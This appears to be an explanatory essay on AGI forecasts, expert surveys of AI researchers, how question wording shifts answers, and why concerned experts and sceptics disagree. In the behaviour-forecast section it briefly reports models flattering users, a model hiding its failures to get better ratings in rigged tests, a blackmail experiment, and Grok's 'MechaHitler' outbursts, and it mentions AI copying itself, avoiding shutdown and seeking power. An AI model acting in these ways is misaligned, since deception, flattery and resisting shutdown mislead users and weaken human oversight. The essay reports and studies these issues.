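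In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. By September AI was not writing 90% of code worldwide, but Amodei said it was doing so at Anthropic and at several companies Anthropic worked with. His forecast gave a deadline and a percentage but did not specify whose code he meant, so both sides could claim to be right.

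Anthropic has said that it expects extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research complained that the company's statements don't make clear how probable it thinks this is, and expected the prediction to be plainly false by the middle of 2027. The researcher expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer at Anthropic a full working day. Models had passed that point on METR's tests by November 2026, but agents inside OpenAI still couldn't complete most research tasks of about that length on their own.

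Dan Williams, a philosopher who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that enthusiasts have predicted AI's capabilities better than many of their critics. Kokotajlo told Collier much the same, though he admitted that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He thinks one of the best forecasters was Shane Legg, who in the 2000s was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s.

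Enthusiasts have been right about benchmarks and mathematics, but their record in other areas is much less impressive. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Kokotajlo's about propaganda are typical of what went wrong. The main exception is revenue, which even enthusiasts underestimated. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong, and four as still undecided.

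### Forecasts about behaviour

Nearly all of these predictions are about what AI would be able to do or what effect it would have, and far fewer are about how it would behave. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases in detail, and only one, Omohundro's list of basic drives, is mainly about behaviour. Omohundro gave no dates or probabilities, and LeCun gave none for his opposing view.

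The two scenarios contain a few forecasts that are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not cleverly deceive people, so there is no obvious warning | 2024 | Depends on what counts as clever |
| Researchers contrive situations where AI could profit from treachery, and then argue about the results | 2025 | Right |
| Models often tell people what they want to hear | late 2025 | Right, but already known |
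| In rigged demonstrations, a model hides its failures to get better ratings | late 2025 | Broadly right |
| No unprompted incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023–2024 | late 2025 | Unclear |

The first two forecasts come from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and the others from AI 2027. The forecast about contrived tests was good, and the blackmail experiment and the dispute over it are the obvious example. But that forecast is about researchers and leaves open whether the models would behave well. The forecast about flattery nearly described the present, because ChatGPT's worst episode of flattery began the month AI 2027 appeared.

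The last forecast is the most interesting, because it predicted that a kind of bad behaviour would not happen and so could have clearly failed. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project treats this as a possible counterexample. The project had tried to define bad behaviour carefully in advance, and its forecast excluded anything that users had prompted a model to say. But Grok's statements were only partly prompted, so the project could not tell whether the forecast had failed.

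Kokotajlo also predicted in 2021 that chatbots would learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way their training rewarded. He expected companies to make chatbots deny having feelings at first, and customers to then push for more interesting answers. He now considers this partly right. Companies did begin with denials and several have since dropped them, but he and Collier agreed that he had probably overestimated the influence of market forces.

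One question in the survey of 421 people asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from "model autonomy" from low to medium. The median answer was a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. This was a forecast about capability, although the question sounds like one about behaviour. The rating measures whether a model could improve itself or avoid being shut down, and it would be the same for a model that never tried.

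AI 2027 gives a 10–20% chance to its most important forecast about behaviour, which is that AI systems will come to want things useful for almost any goal, such as power and knowledge, for their own sake. The forecast has a date, but nobody can score it until researchers have a reliable way to find out what a model wants. Until then, neither the people who expect AGI to seek power nor those who expect it to obey can point to a record of successful predictions on that question.

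## Surveys of experts and explanations of why they disagree

Since forecasters have no track record on how AGI would behave, journalists and governments often ask AI researchers what they expect. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run the best-known surveys since 2016. In October 2023, they invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people.

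Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a combined forecast of a 50% chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date was 2060.

Only a few questions were about behaviour. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. On another question, 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical system's choices.

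Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People often report this as a 5% chance of extinction, although the estimate also covers futures in which everyone survives but machines are in charge.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people fear advanced AI. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists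 did not produce the number, but it also means the number probably owes little to expertise.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents expected 33 of 39 specific tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected the other six, including solving a Millennium Prize problem, to take longer, but AI systems helped to solve two such problems within about three years.

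### How wording changes the answers

The table shows how much the answers depended on the question. The last row comes from a separate survey.

| What differed | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks, or all jobs | 2047 | 2116 |
| Name the year for a given chance, or the chance for a given year | 17 years away | 34 years away |
| Extinction or loss of power from AI in general, or from failure to control it | 5% | 10% |
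| Extinction by 2100 as a percentage, or as "1 in X" | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job, and the predicted dates for these two milestones should be close together. They are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a robot surgeon may make people more cautious than thinking about tasks in general.

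The answers about extinction are inconsistent. Respondents rated extinction or a permanent loss of human power as more likely to result from a failure to control AI than from AI in general, even though failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause those outcomes. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording, which may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

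*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study by the same institute for the "1 in X" result. Respondents who had to answer in that form also saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and their median was 750,000 times lower than that of the other respondents. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents wrote 5% to mean a tiny chance, because many others gave 10% or more and can hardly have meant that too. That is reasonable, but the 5% may still have been a guess made on the spot.

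AI Impacts has kept the wording of its surveys almost identical, so changes between them are more informative than any single forecast date. The move from 2060 to 2047 shows that researchers' expectations shifted after a year of rapid progress.

### Newer surveys

Critics of the AI industry often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute, for example, uses this figure against companies that say AGI is close. AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. Two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked mainly in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% came from North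 America.

The question was about how AGI might be reached, so a researcher who thinks it needs one more idea and will arrive in 2030 could give the same answer as one who expects it in 2130. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" in early 2025 included the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

The share of academics among respondents also affects a survey's results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased models, or they may have taken their jobs because they already expected rapid progress. Despite this disagreement, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research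 as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that it surveys monthly, made up of experts such as computer scientists and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the general public. In April and May 2026, it asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

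In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is about

80% × 50% = 40%

Experts expected the conditional chance to reach 75% by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates gives a 50% overall chance by around 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

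One of the panel's short-term forecasts looked too cautious before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the deadline, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

Such answers are also easy to misreport. In an earlier round, panelists predicted how many of their colleagues would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and the institute at first presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Those are different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The pseudonymous blogger titotal describes the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

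In May and June 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

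| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts evidently think much of the danger depends on the speed of progress. Their answers are weaker evidence about what AGI would try to do. When asked about smaller disasters, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system with its own goals.

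Reports of what "experts" believe mean little unless they specify which experts, because people who follow AI forecasting closely expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. The 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

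Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded.

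### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or good judgment. The evidence is adequate for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent systems escaping control, or a tested theory of when they would.

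People therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants often supported their answers with speculative stories, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

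Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show whose estimate to trust, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Identifying the better forecaster from their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts.

That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the tiny difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second forecaster never goes below ε. Her average score is then worse by ε³/3, and the variance of the difference is about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be roughly

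*N* ≈ 8 / ε²

or 80,000 when ε is 1%. Only about 800 of these would be about events with a probability below 1%, so a tournament that concentrated on rare events could detect the exaggeration. But it would show how someone judges rare floods or coups, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that this skill may not carry over to AI.

Grace answers in the FAQ that policy decisions always depend on guesses about the future, even if nobody states them. We can often infer the guess from the decision. If a government rejects a precaution as too expensive when it would cost a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the government is acting as if the probability of that loss were below one in a thousand.

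A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they make such a guess themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. Another reader objected that it is unclear what forecasters assume people will do about the danger. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. The reader wrote that AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing products. If a forecaster estimates a 1% risk because she expects strict safety rules, her estimate is not an argument against having those rules.

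Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. This is a good case against basing a ban on one numerical estimate, but governments that do nothing are also relying on a guess.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that don't force it into a single probability. For example, an expert might say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%. A precaution that is worthwhile even at 0.1% is then justified, one that isn't worthwhile even at 10% is not, and debate can focus on the rest.

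### An attempt to reach agreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why estimates differ so much. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting together. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

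| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

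Hardly anyone in either group was persuaded by the other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become far more capable than people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

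The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a future in which people were healthy but powerless didn't count. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. For example, a concerned participant might start at 25% and give some reassuring event a 20% chance. If she would drop to 6.2% when it happened and rise to 29.7% when it didn't, her estimates are consistent, because

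20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two groups expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They expected to disagree almost as much in 2030, even though people will know much more about AI by then.

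Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to participants' more general views. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, where doubts about each step compound. In a six-step argument like Carlsmith's, someone who gives each step a 79% probability ends up at about 25%, while someone who gives each step 32% ends up at about 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

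### Splitting arguments into premises

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and split each argument into its premises. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs.

They also looked for the root of each disagreement, the point on which the rest of it depended. About 40% of the roots were claims about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, and 11% were about values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots. The main division was between guests who thought engineers would design AI without dangerous drives and guests who thought such drives could emerge without anyone intending them. LeCun and Omohundro disagree about the same thing.

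Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer about 43% of the premises about values from the rest of the argument and may have missed some conflicts. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked. Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar result by a completely different method, which makes the finding more credible.

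Koçak and colleagues conclude that research could narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts. But the collaboration suggests that this will be slow, because its participants expected the evidence due by 2030 to narrow their disagreement very little.

### Explanations by interest and culture

Other writers explain the disagreement by the interests that claims about AGI serve. AI Now argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors funding the few companies that control the necessary data and computing power, and helps those companies excuse the harm they cause. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, has defended data centres' effect on the climate by saying that AI is the best hope of solving climate change. AI Now thinks warnings about extinction also help the industry, because they make its products look extremely powerful. Hanna and Bender, in Tech Policy Press, recommend asking anyone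 who promises or threatens AGI which social problems they want to paper over. Mueller, who calls AGI an illusion, also says talk of it distracts from present harms.

AI researchers don't seem to be distracted in this way. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the other ten scenarios, including AI systems with the wrong goals. The complaint may be fairer when made about politicians, who have less time for the subject.

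Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that shared assumptions, as well as money, influence experts' views. They say that people often go into AI because they already believe it will change the world, and that a high estimate of the probability of doom has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They cite Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, who describe a close-knit community that produces knowledge and builds social ties at the same time. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar among participants on both sides, for whom one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

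Defenders reply that many people who warn about AI gain nothing from it. Williams notes that those who expect superintelligence soon include pioneers of the field and successful forecasters outside the AI companies. Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies that regulation could hurt, and the founders of Mechanize would have to close their company if the policies Yudkowsky and Soares propose were adopted. Academics who have spent their careers on other methods may be reluctant to accept that larger neural networks are enough.

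Knowing about these interests helps us decide how much to trust someone's word. An umbrella seller would predict rain in any weather, so nobody should rely on his forecast. But his forecast doesn't make rain less likely either, and we still have to look at the sky. We should likewise judge Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI on other evidence, rather than accept it on his word or reject it because of his interests.

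Shared assumptions also reduce the value of large surveys. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers are worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,778 answers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably make some of the same mistakes. Asking another thousand of them would hardly help.

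None of this settles whether the belief is true. Alarm about an atomic bomb spread in 1939 and 1940 through a small circle of physicists, many of them refugees with strong personal reasons to fear a German bomb. A sociologist could have explained their belief well without learning whether a uranium bomb would work.

### Doubting the speed or the direction

Williams sorts sceptics by what they doubt. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction covers both the direction of change and its speed and scale. Williams is sceptical, partly because predicting the fastest transformation in history requires extraordinary evidence. But he thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that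 change will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than predicted.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration fit this description. They expected AI to overtake people in most economically relevant fields this century, but to take centuries longer to become the main force in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is also mostly about speed and scale. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that AI is heading there at all, as does AI Now when it says that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already made. That claim became very hard to defend in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

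Williams's distinction applies to what AI will be able to do and how much it will change the world. Two people can agree on both and still disagree about whether AGI would obey its operators. But someone who doubts only how fast AI will advance can't dismiss the question of how AGI would behave, because her view implies that people will still have to answer it, though with more time to run tests.
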